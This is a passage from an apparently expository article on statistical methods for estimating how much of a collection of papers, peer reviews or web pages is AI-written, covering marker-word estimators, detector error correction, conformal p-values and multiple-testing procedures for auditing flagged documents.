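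Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, gave Holzwarth and colleagues' estimator a harder test, and it did worse. On the full text of astronomy papers, it estimated an AI share of 47% for 2025 using 38 marker words, but 51% using ten words that AI use should not make more common, such as "galaxy", "redshift" and "temperature".

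They blame the length of the papers. The median body text grew from about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025, and a longer paper is more likely to contain any given word at least once. This doesn't prove the biomedical estimates wrong, since they come from a different collection and use many more marker words. But it is a good reason to trust the 89% for whole papers less than the 67% and 68% for abstracts and Discussion extracts, which hardly vary in length.

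Saad and Ting's own method counts the marker words in a paper relative to its length. They use 392 papers whose authors disclosed AI use to estimate how heavily AI-assisted authors use these words. If human use of the marker words continued its pre-2020 trend, 54% of astronomy papers in 2025 had AI help, with a statistical margin of 8 percentage points either way. If human use stopped changing in 2020, the figure is about 80%. More data from 2025 cannot settle which assumption is right, because the human writing from that year is mixed with AI text.

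Tests on old papers can't rule out a change that ChatGPT caused in human writing. People who read a lot of AI text may pick up its vocabulary, which would make the estimates too high. Others avoid words known as signs of AI, which would make the estimates too low. Saad and Ting found that "delve" peaked in 2024 and then fell towards its old frequency, while "underscore" and "notably" were still rising in 2026. By their estimate, AI-assisted papers used marker words at 3.5 times the human rate in 2023 but only 1.5 times in 2026. Kobak and colleagues expect imitation to be slower and weaker than direct AI editing. That is plausible for an abrupt rise within two years of ChatGPT's release, but it becomes less plausible each year.

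### AI text without marker words

The pooled estimate is tight only if AI-assisted documents are much less likely than human ones to contain no marker word, so a p_LLM close to 1 is not enough. In the worldwide figures for the fixed pool, q was 95% and the expected p_human was about 84%, which gives the estimate of 68%. If just 2% of AI-assisted papers contain no marker word, the true figure is 78%.

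Lee measured p_LLM directly for a pool of 47 Korean marker words by having five language models write or edit abstracts. When the models drafted abstracts of realistic length, 61% to 70% contained at least one of the words. When they rewrote a rough draft, 40% to 48% did. When they only polished an existing abstract, 26% to 35% did, compared with 24% of the same abstracts before polishing. The pool is much smaller than the one for biomedical papers, so these percentages don't apply there, but they suggest that the method can barely detect very light editing.

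AI use heavier than polishing seems to be common in astronomy. Almost all astronomy authors who disclosed AI use said it was for grammar, clarity or language editing, yet their papers used marker words at 2.6 to 6.8 times the background rate. Either what they call editing involves much more rewriting than Lee's polishing prompt, or AI editing leaves more traces in English than in Korean.

### Assistance and authorship

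A paper counts towards the 89% if AI rewrote one paragraph of it in a recognisable style. This is a much lower bar than AI having written the paper, and lower than the substantial change that the AI share is meant to capture. In December 2025, 89% of whole papers showed signs of AI help, but only 40% of random 255-word extracts from them did (last row of the table). Even those 40% could be the author's own sentences with the wording changed. Gray said that current tools can't tell text that AI generated from text that it only polished, according to *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象*, a Chinese news report on the study (王, 2026).

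Surveys of researchers offer a rough check that doesn't depend on word counts. Holzwarth and colleagues collected about a dozen. In 2023, between 20% and 27% of respondents said they used AI for tasks such as refining text or writing manuscripts, and the word-based estimate for whole papers that year was 19%. In a survey of 816 researchers that ended in April 2024, 43% used AI directly for writing. By mid-2025, more than 70% of respondents to a survey by the publisher Wiley used it for writing assistance, and the estimate for that year's papers was 77%.

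The match is encouraging, but surveys and the word-based estimate measure different things. Surveys count people who use AI at least some of the time, who may not use it on every paper. The word-based estimate is a share of papers, most of which have several authors, any of whom could have used AI. Survey respondents may also underreport their use.

Formal disclosure is a much worse guide to how common AI use is. Saad and Ting found that only 0.81% of astronomy papers from 2025 disclosed AI use, which is about one disclosure for every 66 papers with signs of AI help. Abrishami's *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools* reports a higher rate in biology, where 17% of preprints acknowledge using a language model, though not necessarily for writing.

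## Counting flagged documents and correcting the count

The commonest way to estimate an AI share is to run a detector on a sample of documents and report the percentage it flags. This takes no reference vocabulary and no projected trend. But the percentage includes human documents that the detector flagged by mistake, and it leaves out AI documents that the detector missed. If α is the AI share, then on average

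flagged share = power × α + false-positive rate × (1 − α).

With 90% power and a 1% false-positive rate, as in the earlier example, the detector flags 1.9% of a collection that is 1% AI-written, but only 45.5% of one that is half AI-written. False positives and false negatives cancel when α equals the false-positive rate divided by the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates, here 1/(1 + 10), or 9.1%. The flagged share is too high when α is below that point and too low when α is above it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same bias in language models that grade other models' answers.

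An auditor who knows both error rates can undo the bias. The formula above is the same as

flagged share = false-positive rate + α × (power − false-positive rate),

and solving for α gives

α = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (power − false-positive rate).

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. If the detector flags 10% of the collection, the corrected share is (10 − 1)/(90 − 1), or 10.1%, so the correction barely changes the result. If it flags 2%, the corrected share is 1/89, or 1.1%, so the raw share is nearly double the corrected share.

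The correction uses the same formula as the one-word mixture, with a flag in place of the word. The flag is a much better marker because its rates in human and AI text differ by 89 percentage points, compared with 9 for the word.

### When the error rates are themselves estimates

Nobody knows a detector's error rates exactly. An auditor measures them on test documents of known origin, and a test set of a few hundred can easily be off by half a point. Lee and colleagues' interval for the corrected share takes this into account. Leaving out their adjustments for small samples, the standard error is

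√( F(1 − F)/n + (1 − α)² f(1 − f)/h + α² w(1 − w)/a ) / (w − f),

where F is the flagged share of n documents, f is the false-positive rate measured on h human documents, and w is the power measured on a AI documents. The three terms under the root are the chance errors in F, f and w.

Suppose the detector flags 2% of the collection, and the auditor measured its power on 500 AI documents.

| Documents in the collection | Human test documents | 95% interval for the AI share |
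|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.1% to 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.2% to 2.1% |
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 0.8% to 1.4% |

When the AI share is low, almost all the uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, so testing the detector on more human text helps a lot, but scanning a hundred times as many documents barely helps. When the AI share is high, uncertainty about the detector's power matters most. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing up a limited test set. It gives about 15 human documents for every AI document when the detector flags 2% of the collection, and about three AI documents for every human one when it flags 50%.

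The corrected share can also fall below zero. If the detector flags only 0.5% of a collection, the formula gives −0.6%. This can happen by chance, or because the human documents in the collection are easier for the detector to classify correctly than those in the test set. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to estimate how often different reviewers make similar points, replaces negative results with zero. That is reasonable for a single estimate, but it makes an average over many small groups too high, because negative estimates are raised to zero while estimates that are too high are left unchanged. A result far below zero is useful because it means that the assumed false-positive rate is wrong for that collection.

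### Carrying error rates over to a new collection

The test set doesn't need to have the same AI share as the collection. An auditor can measure both error rates on a set that is half AI-written and apply them to a collection where the share is 2%. A simpler-looking correction, which multiplies the number of flags by the test set's positive predictive value, lacks this advantage because that value changes with the AI share. Lee and colleagues compare several corrections in a simulation where the test set and the collection have different AI shares, and only the Rogan-Gladen version stays unbiased.

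The power and the false-positive rate do have to carry over. The table shows the corrected share when the true rates in the collection are 90% and 1%, as assumed, and when one of them is worse.

| Flagged share | Power 90%, false positives 1% | Power 90%, false positives 4.5% | Power 60%, false positives 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.1% | −2.9% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 10.1% | 6.4% | 15.3% |
| 35% | 38.2% | 35.7% | 57.6% |

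A wrong false-positive rate can reduce a low estimate to zero but has little effect on a high one. A wrong figure for power distorts the estimate most, in percentage points, when AI text is common.

Auditors can check the false-positive rate with a negative control from the same source. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, did this after arXiv restricted review and position papers in computer science, citing a rise in AI-written ones. They first applied the adjective-based mixture model to papers from 2020 to 2022, when the true AI share was close to zero for both review papers and other papers. The model estimated 13.1% for review papers and 1.9% for the rest, so without a correction, review papers would have seemed far more AI-written than other papers before ChatGPT existed.

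Elazar and Antoniak therefore corrected each group with its own control. The estimates for 2025 were 28.2% for review papers and 18.9% for the others. The commercial detector Pangram flagged none of the control papers, so they did not correct its figures, which were 43.3% and 23.3%. Both methods gave a higher share for review papers, but their estimates of that share differ by 15 points. A negative control corrects for false positives, but it can't show how much AI text each method misses or whether the two methods count the same things as AI.

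Old collections can't be used to measure power, because they contain no AI text. Auditors have to use benchmarks instead, and the result depends on which ones they choose. Visokay and colleagues found that the power of the open Pangram model on English text ranged from 66% to 100% across benchmarks it had not trained on. Including a benchmark that overlapped with its training data would have raised its average measured power on fully AI-generated text from about 73% to 90%. Dividing by that inflated figure would have made their estimate of the AI share about 20% too low, in relative terms.

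### One in five reviews at ICLR 2026

Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reports the best-known count of this kind. Pangram ran its own AI detector on the public reviews for ICLR 2026 and classed 15,899 as fully AI-generated. More than half of all the reviews showed some AI involvement, from light editing upwards. As a negative control, Pangram also ran the detector on the reviews from 2022, which numbered more than 10,000 according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review*. The detector classed none of these as fully AI-generated and 12 as AI-edited to some degree.

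As a rule of thumb, a detector that makes no mistakes on m documents could plausibly still have a false-positive rate as high as 3/m. This detector made none on 10,000, so its rate could be as high as 0.03%. The 2026 conference had about 75,800 reviews, of which about 60,000 were not fully AI-generated. At that rate, the detector would wrongly class about 18 of those 60,000 as fully AI-generated, and subtracting them would not change the 21%.

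Emi made no correction for AI reviews that the detector missed. If its power was 90%, the share rises to about 23%.

The 2022 control contains only human reviews, so it shows that the detector rarely mistakes human text for AI text, but not how often it mistakes an AI-edited review for a fully AI-generated one. Roughly 30% of the 2026 reviews fell into the edited categories. If the true edited share was about that, and the detector mislabeled a tenth of those reviews as fully AI-generated, this alone would add 3 percentage points to the measured share of fully AI-generated reviews. The evidence that AI played some part in a large fraction of the reviews is therefore stronger than the evidence that AI wrote 21% of them outright.

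### One web page in ten, or one in three

The most careful uncorrected count of web pages is in Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026). They sampled 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives publicly accessible web pages about once a month, drawing 10,000 at random from each of 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026. The open Pangram model scored each page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI), and they flagged every page that scored 0.2 or more.

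The detector flagged 10% of English pages in the July 2026 crawl. The crawl covers pages that were online that month, and many of them are older than ChatGPT. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, the detector flagged 35%. But only 10% to 15% of pages in a crawl carry a date in their code, and those are not a random sample. News sites and blogs, for example, probably date their pages more often than shops do. The 35% is an estimate for dated pages, and these data are not enough to determine how well it applies to undated ones.

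Pew Research Center did not correct either figure for detector errors. The model flagged about 1% of pages in the crawls from before ChatGPT, which the researchers attributed mostly to false positives. Subtracting that 1% makes little difference to the 10% and 35% figures. Missed AI text could matter more. Visokay and colleagues measured a power of 72% for the same model on one benchmark, using their own threshold. With that power and a 1% false-positive rate, the 10% rises to 12.7% and the 35% to 48%.

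False positives greatly affect some of the smaller comparisons. In the 2026 crawls, the detector flagged 9.35% of .com pages and 1.03% of .edu pages, a ratio of about nine to one. In 2021 and 2022, it had flagged about 1.07% and 0.52%, respectively. Subtracting these baselines leaves 8.3% and 0.5%, which raises the ratio to about sixteen to one. Around half of the .edu flags are probably mistakes, but there were only 16 .edu flags, so neither ratio is precise.

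### Agreeing on 96% of pages

To check whether the result depended on the detector, Bestvater and colleagues also ran 62,370 pages through Pangram 3.3, a commercial model from the same company. The two models agreed on 96% of pages, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.61. Kappa measures how much better the agreement is than chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

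The 96% agreement sounds much better than the kappa of 0.61 because most pages are human-written, and two detectors that rarely flag anything would agree on most pages even if they flagged them at random. Suppose each model flags 5.4% of pages, which would fit both published numbers. If they picked those pages at random, they would both flag 0.3% and both pass 89.5%, so they would agree on 89.8%. Kappa is then (96 − 89.8)/(100 − 89.8), or 0.61.

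In this example, the two models flag the same 3.4% of pages, and each flags another 2% that the other does not. They therefore agree on fewer than half of the pages that at least one of them flags. Their estimates of the AI share are still equal because the disagreements cancel out.

Even the similar totals are weaker support than they look. The researchers chose the 0.2 threshold to make the open model's results closely match those of Pangram 3.3, so some of the agreement is automatic. Models from one company may also miss the same AI texts. On one benchmark, Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram 4, a later commercial version, missed 36% of the AI texts that the open model missed, but only 4% of those that the open model caught.

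### Why the web estimates differ

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) also arrived at about 35%, but this was the share of new websites that Pangram v3 classed as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. For each month from August 2022 to May 2025, they sampled pages that the Internet Archive had captured for the first time. They took at most one page per host, so a large site counted no more than a small one. They kept English pages with a paragraph of at least 100 words and gave Pangram only the longest paragraph.

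The 35% figure was not corrected for detector errors. The flagged share was about zero before ChatGPT's release, so false positives are unlikely to have added much. There is little evidence on power. Pangram v3 made no mistakes on the study's longer test texts, but the test used only 20 AI texts and 20 human texts for each range of lengths. By the 3/m rule, the detector could miss up to 15% of AI texts and still pass such a test. If it missed 15%, the corrected share would be 41%.

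Pew Research Center presents its 35% as broadly in line with this result. Both figures suggest that AI text is common on newer pages, but one covers dated pages from almost four years and the other covers websites that were new in 2025, so the match is partly luck.

Of the three groups, only Visokay and colleagues correct for both kinds of error. They let the false-positive rate vary with a page's language, length and type of domain, and with how central its website is in the web's network of links. They estimated these rates from 30 crawls made before 2022 and relied on benchmarks for the detector's power. The correction is essential for pages that mix English with another language. The detector mistakenly flagged 28.5% of such pages from before 2022, which is more than the corrected estimate of 20.2% for August 2026.

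| Study | What the figure describes | AI share | Corrected for false positives? | Corrected for missed AI text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages online in July 2026 | 10% | No (about 1%) | No |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Those with a date after ChatGPT's release | 35% | No | No |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English websites new by mid-2025 | 35% | No (near zero) | No |
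| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language, August 2026 | 24% | Yes | Yes |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | 33% | Yes | Yes |

Pew's 10% and Visokay and colleagues' 33% both describe English pages in Common Crawl, a month apart, and both rest mainly on the open Pangram model. Much of the gap comes from which pages each analysis counts. Visokay and colleagues strip out menus and other boilerplate and keep only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which excludes about two-fifths of all captured pages. They estimate that without this step, their detector would flag between 13% and 19% of English pages. They say this range brackets Pew's 10%, but the whole range is above 10%. Different thresholds may explain some of the remaining gap.

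Their correction also depends on an assumption that web data cannot test. Once AI text is common, flags could rise because there is more of it or because the detector wrongly flags more of the newer human pages. Visokay and colleagues let the error rates shift once, after 2021, which gives an estimate of 23.6% (95% interval 22.9% to 24.4%). With no shift, the estimate is 27.7%, but that version fits the data much worse. In a pilot on part of the data, they instead let the false-positive rate drift gradually. That version fit about equally well, and its estimate for the latest crawls ranged from 9% to 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed.

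## The case for calibrated detectors: error guarantees over thousands of tests

Correcting a count removes false positives from the total but leaves them on the list of flagged documents. Supporters of calibrated detectors argue that statistics can limit those too, even if the detector is imperfect and nobody understands how it arrives at a score. The auditor only has to run the detector on enough comparable documents that are known to be written by humans, then choose a threshold that provably limits false flags over the whole audit. If the detector is bad, the audit misses more AI text, but the limit on false flags still holds.

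### Ranking a document among human ones

The first step turns a score into a p-value without assuming anything about how scores are distributed. The auditor collects n human documents, called the calibration set, and keeps them apart from any text used to train the detector. For a new document with score s, the conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s) / (n + 1).

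With 999 calibration documents, a new document has a p-value of 5/1,000, or 0.005, if four of them score at least as high as it does. If none do, its p-value is 0.001, the lowest possible.

The proof that this works is short. Suppose a human wrote the new document and it is exchangeable with the calibration documents, meaning that shuffling all n + 1 of them would not change their joint distribution. If there are no ties, the new document's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (the highest) to n + 1, and that rank is the numerator of p. A p-value of α or less requires a rank of at most α(n + 1), which has probability at most α. Ties can only increase p, so they can't cause extra false flags. Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues (2026) write out this argument, including ties, in *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening*.

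The 1 in the numerator stands for the new document itself. With 20 calibration documents, a human-written document has a 1 in 21 chance of outscoring them all, but without the 1 its p-value would be zero.

The proof does not depend on the quality of the detector and would hold even for one that returned random numbers. It does assume exchangeability, and critics doubt that the human documents in a real audit meet that condition.

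Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Bounding False Positives*, say their work is the first to apply conformal methods to AI text detection. They found that detector scores depended heavily on text length, so a single threshold for all lengths missed most of the AI text. They therefore set a separate threshold for each range of lengths, calibrating on 5,000 human-written texts from each dataset.

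### One calibration set for the whole audit

The bound of α applies to the average false-positive rate over all the calibration sets the auditor might have drawn. Any particular set gives a rate somewhat above or below α. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2023) show in *Testing for outliers with conformal p-values* that this rate follows a beta distribution exactly. With 999 calibration documents and a cut-off of p ≤ 0.01, it averages 1% and lies between about 0.5% and 1.7% in 95% of draws. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, found almost the same range in a simulation with 1,000 calibration passages. With 100 passages, the range was 0.02% to 3.7%.

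An auditor normally uses the same calibration set for every document, so an unlucky set affects the entire audit. Bates and colleagues offer adjusted p-values that hold for the auditor's particular set, with a chosen level of confidence. The adjustment is easy to calculate for a single threshold fixed in advance. An auditor with 999 calibration documents who wants to be 95% sure that the false-positive rate is at most 1% has to flag at p ≤ 0.005 instead of 0.01.

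### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

A valid p-value limits the error for one document, and three standard procedures extend that limit to a list of documents. Below, m is the number of documents tested and α is the error rate the auditor will accept for the whole list.

Bonferroni's correction flags a document if its p-value is at most α/m. Each human-written document then has at most an α/m chance of a false flag. The chance of at least one false flag, called the family-wise error rate (FWER), can't exceed the sum of these chances, which is at most α. This holds even if the p-values depend on one another. *TextSeal* (2026), a watermarking scheme, applies the same correction when it searches many passages of a single document.

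Holm's procedure gains a little power by relaxing the cut-off after each flag. It compares the smallest p-value with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), the next with α/(m − 2), and stops at the first p-value above its cut-off. To see why the FWER is still at most α, let h be the number of human documents. At most m − h documents, all of them AI, can come before the first falsely flagged human document, so its cut-off is at most α/h. A false flag therefore requires at least one of the h human documents to have a p-value of α/h or less. Each has at most an α/h chance of this, so the chance that any of them does is at most α.

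The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate (FDR) instead. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the first k documents.

Here are the six smallest p-values from a collection of ten documents, with α = 5% and 999 calibration documents. The other four are above 0.2.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Holm cut-off | Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off |
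|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.080 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |

Bonferroni flags two documents, Holm three and Benjamini-Hochberg five. Benjamini-Hochberg flags the fourth document, even though it misses its own cut-off, because the fifth document passes.

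The reasoning behind Benjamini-Hochberg is easier to see in terms of raw scores. Gui, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *ACS*, describe an equivalent rule that estimates, for any threshold s, what fraction of the flags would be false:

estimated false fraction = m × (1 + calibration scores ≥ s) / (n + 1) ÷ (scores in the collection ≥ s).

The first part estimates how many documents would score that high if humans had written the whole collection. The auditor uses the lowest threshold that keeps the estimate at or below α.

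The auditor usually has to choose a detector and an analysis plan before looking at the results, because trying several and keeping the best would invalidate the guarantee. Gui and colleagues' method relaxes this requirement. It sets documents aside one at a time, starting with the least suspicious, and lets the analyst use information from those documents to re-rank the rest while still controlling the FDR. They tested it on drug discovery and on choosing trustworthy model outputs, and they say it would work for finding outliers with slight changes.

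### How many human documents it takes

With n calibration documents, a conformal p-value can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), so a strict cut-off requires a large calibration set. For 10,000 documents and a FWER of 5%, Bonferroni's cut-off is 0.05/10,000, or 0.000005. The auditor needs at least 199,999 calibration documents to be able to flag any document, even one with blatant AI use. Holm's method doesn't help, because its first cut-off is the same.

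With Benjamini-Hochberg, the requirement depends on how many documents end up on the list.

| Documents flagged, out of 10,000 | Cut-off at an FDR of 5% | Calibration documents needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000005 | 199,999 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 19,999 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 1,999 |
| 500 | 0.0025 | 399 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 199 |

*Semi-supervised multiple testing* (Mary and Roquain, 2021), which deals with the search for faint galaxies among millions of candidates, reached the same numbers. If about k of the true signals are strong enough to detect, the procedure performs nearly as well as if the auditor knew the human score distribution perfectly once n reaches about m/(kα). For k = 500, m/(kα) is 400. The paper also proves that when n is much smaller than m and signals may be rare, no procedure can both control the FDR and come close to that performance. So an auditor needs the most calibration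 documents to flag anything at all in a collection with very little AI text.

In peer review, Bonferroni can require far more calibration data than Benjamini-Hochberg. Liang and colleagues had about 40,000 ICLR reviews from before ChatGPT. As a calibration set, these would let Bonferroni cover at most 2,000 reviews at a FWER of 5%. To cover the roughly 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026, Bonferroni would need about 1.5 million calibration reviews. Benjamini-Hochberg could cover ICLR 2026 with the existing 40,000, provided that at least 38 reviews qualified.

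These numbers are bare minimums. A cut-off at the highest score among 399 human documents depends entirely on one document. *IdeaLens* (2026), which presents a detector for AI ideas in long texts, calibrates on 80,000 human documents and sets a threshold only where at least 25 of them are expected to score above it. By that stricter standard, the audit with 500 flags needs 10,000 calibration documents, and a Bonferroni correction over 10,000 documents needs five million.

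### The dependence that a shared calibration set creates

Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 proof assumed independent p-values, but conformal p-values from one calibration set are dependent. If the calibration documents happen to have low scores, every new document looks more suspicious than it should.

Bates and colleagues show that the correlation between the p-values of any two human documents is 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of calibration documents. With 999 calibration documents, the correlation is only about 0.001, but it applies to every pair of human documents in the audit. Suppose an auditor flags at p ≤ 0.01 in a collection with 9,000 human documents. The expected number of false flags is 90, whether or not the p-values are independent. The actual number would typically be within about 9 of that if they were independent, but the shared calibration set widens this to about 30.

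Bonferroni and Holm remain valid under this dependence because their proofs only add up probabilities. Benjamini-Hochberg also remains valid because, as Bates and colleagues proved, the p-values have positive regression dependence on a subset. Roughly, finding that one human document has a higher p-value never makes high p-values less likely for the others. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the formal definition and states that Benjamini-Hochberg controls the FDR under this condition. *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (2024) explains that the dependence takes this form because every p-value is a rank against the same scores, so a change in those scores moves all the p-values in the same direction.

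The true FDR is at most α times the fraction of human documents. If half the collection is AI-written, a 5% target gives an FDR of 2.5% or less. Bates and colleagues also proved that the auditor may estimate the human fraction from the data and loosen the cut-offs accordingly, which is known as Storey's correction.

All of these results again describe an average over calibration sets. If a collection has 9,500 human documents and 500 AI documents that all score higher than every human one, then with 399 calibration documents the list of flagged documents includes about 24 human ones on average, so between 4% and 5% of it is wrong. But in one audit in twenty, an unlucky calibration set results in more than 70 human documents on the list, or about 13% of it. With 10,000 calibration documents and about the same cut-off, the number exceeded in one audit in twenty is under 40. The theorem covers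 both audits, but an organisation that plans to run only one should prefer the larger calibration set.

### One innocent person in twenty

If each document has a different author, an FDR of 5% means that about one flagged person in twenty is innocent, which may be acceptable for triage but not for penalties. The risk also varies within the list. Suppose that a cut-off of 0.001 flags 470 AI documents and 9 human ones, and that loosening it to 0.0025 adds 30 AI documents and about 14 human ones. Only about 4% of the whole list is then human, but nearly a third of the added documents are. People close to the cut-off therefore face much more than a 5% risk of a false accusation, even though the blatant cases at the top keep the overall error rate low.

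Benjamini-Hochberg also makes the verdict on one document depend on the others. In a collection of 10,000, a document with a p-value of 0.002 is flagged only if at least 400 documents are flagged in total. An honest writer with an unusual style could pass in one collection and be flagged in another where more people used AI. This makes sense statistically, since a high score is better evidence of AI use where AI use is common, but it would be hard to explain to a student.

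With a FWER of 5%, the list has a 95% chance of containing no innocent people, which is a much better basis for action against individuals. But this guarantee covers only one audit. Across twenty independent audits, each with a FWER of exactly 5%, the chance of at least one false accusation is 64%.

How much AI text a strict threshold misses depends on the detector. In *NormDetect*, Cui, Meng and Tang (2026) report 55.5% power at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, on web texts that include many altered to evade detection. They set the threshold using 3,000 human documents and checked the false positives in each section of the data on 7,521 others. If both rates held in a collection of 10,000 documents, 10% of them AI-generated, the detector would flag 555 AI documents and 9 human ones, so fewer than 2% of the flags would be wrong. The best argument for calibrated detectors is that nearly all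 of their flags can be correct even when they miss almost half of the AI text.

At an AI share of 1%, the same threshold would flag about 56 AI documents and 10 human ones, so 15% of the flags would be wrong. Benjamini-Hochberg would set a stricter threshold, which would lower power. Bonferroni couldn't flag anything, because 3,000 calibration documents are enough only for collections of up to 150 documents.

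### What recent methods guarantee

Most recent methods limit the error for a single document. An auditor can apply one of the list procedures to their p-values, but the papers usually report power at much looser thresholds than a large audit needs.

Zhou and colleagues (January 2026) calibrate their detector by domain. They collected more than 370,000 human texts from before ChatGPT in eight domains, including news, medicine and legislation, and they rank each new text among the human texts from its own domain. If the user doesn't know the domain, the detector reports the largest of the eight p-values, which is the cautious choice. They prove only that the false-positive rate approaches its target as the calibration set grows. But their formula is the conformal p-value except in how it treats ties, so if the texts are exchangeable, the false-positive rate should stay at or below its target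 for a calibration set of any size, as long as the detector was not trained on the calibration texts.

With a target of 1%, the measured false-positive rate was between 0% and 2.7% across the eight domains, and the power was between 83% and 99%. The 2.7%, for news, probably represents only four texts, since the published rates are all multiples of about 1/150, which suggests around 150 test texts per domain. On RAID, an outside benchmark, the same target gave a false-positive rate of 0.7%, but the power fell to 45%. Raising the target to 5% gave a false-positive rate of 5% and a power of 78%. The detector's public website uses 5% by default, which would produce about 450 false flags in a collection with 9,000 human-written documents.

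Janga and Zhan (November 2026) calibrate by length. Many detectors average a statistic over the tokens of a text (words or pieces of words), and an average over fewer tokens varies more. If human texts of every length have the same mean score, a threshold that gives a false-positive rate of α at n₀ tokens gives

1 − Φ(z × √(n/n₀))

at n tokens, where Φ is the normal distribution function and z is the point that a normal variable exceeds with probability α. A rate of 1% becomes 5% at half the length and 12% at a quarter.

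They tested this on Binoculars, a detector that compares how predictable a text is to two related language models. With a target false-positive rate of 5%, a threshold set on 200-token passages flagged 29% of 10-token human passages. A simpler detector based on log-likelihood flagged only 1%, because its mean score for human text falls in short passages. Calibrating separately at each length brought the average false-positive rate to about 5.0% for all three detectors they tested, at all six lengths. However, that rate was for a mix of three kinds of text, and at 50 tokens the log-likelihood detector still wrongly flagged 13.2% of Wikipedia passages but only 0.8% of news passages.

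Janga and Zhan also propose that a detector give no verdict at lengths where it catches too little AI text. For each length, they estimate the detector's power on a separate set of AI passages. If even the upper end of the confidence interval is below a chosen floor, the detector abstains for all texts of that length. The error bound still holds because the decision to abstain doesn't depend on the text under examination. With a floor of 80%, every detector abstained at every length up to 200 tokens. With a floor of 50%, only Binoculars at 200 tokens gave verdicts, with 59% power. They estimate that the log-likelihood detector would need about 1,100 tokens to reach 80% power.

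Mandap and colleagues (September 2026) address a subtler source of error, which is checking the same document several times. An auditor might run one detector on the opening of a document, then a second detector, then both on a longer extract, and raise an alert if any result looks suspicious. With twelve independent looks, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, a human-written document has an 11% chance of triggering an alert. The paper offers two solutions. The first is to list all the possible looks in advance and divide the allowed error rate between them, as in a Bonferroni correction. With twelve equal shares and a total of 1%, this takes at least 1,199 calibration documents. The second is to fix the order of the looks in advance, run every calibration document through all of them, and compare the new document with the highest score each calibration document reached. This needs only 99 calibration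 documents, and the auditor may stop early. The paper is purely theoretical and reports no tests of power. Its guarantee covers one document at a time, and Mandap and colleagues state that it does not extend to a collection.

### Changing what counts as innocent

The methods so far treat human authorship as the null hypothesis. *Watermark in the Classroom* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead uses compliance with a teacher's rules. For example, a teacher might let students use AI to correct grammar but not to write. A watermark test checks only whether AI was used, not whether that use was allowed. In the paper's simulation, a teacher who flagged essays with a watermark p-value below 0.05 would flag 4% of purely human essays, but 25.5% of essays with permitted grammar corrections.

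They have AI make the permitted edits to a set of old essays, then rank each new submission's watermark score among the scores of those edited essays. They tested this on 8,884 essays by non-native English speakers, with calibration sets of 30, 50 and 200 essays. The average false-positive rate stayed at or below about 5%. When the rules allowed only grammar corrections and a student had AI expand the essay or write most of it, power was close to 100% even with 30 calibration essays. Power was below 50% when the student went beyond grammar corrections only by having AI smooth out awkward sentences. Violations become harder to detect as a teacher permits more AI use.

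Non-native speakers need separate treatment because grammar correction changes more of their text and leaves a stronger watermark. When the calibration set combined 385 essays by native speakers with 5 by non-native speakers, the false-positive rate for non-native speakers was 12.7%. Giving more weight to calibration essays with scores typical of non-native speakers reduced it to between 6.4% and 9.7%, depending on the version. Five non-native essays were too few to calibrate on alone, since a 5% cut-off requires at least 19. Calibrating on only 30 non-native essays gave a false-positive rate of 3.4% and 99.9% power against AI expansion, so for a strict grammar-only rule, a small set of non-native essays worked better than a large set of mostly native ones.

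The 5% still applies to each student separately. In a class of 100 who all follow the rules, about five false flags are expected. A Bonferroni correction could keep the chance of any false flag in that class to 5%, but it would require 1,999 calibration essays.

*A Distribution-Free Framework for Rewrite-Based Human-text Detection via Knockoff Filtering* (Liu, June 2026) offers control of the false discovery rate (FDR), but it reverses the usual null hypothesis. Its null is that AI wrote the text, so a "discovery" is a text selected as human. The bound limits the share of AI text among the texts accepted as human, but it doesn't limit false accusations.

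The method has a language model rewrite every text and subtracts the rewrite's score from the original's. If AI wrote the original, the original and the rewrite should be interchangeable, and the difference is as likely to be negative as positive. Human originals tend to give positive differences. The number of texts with a difference of −c or lower therefore estimates how many AI texts have a difference of c or higher. The method picks the smallest c for which

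(1 + number of differences ≤ −c) / (number of differences ≥ c)

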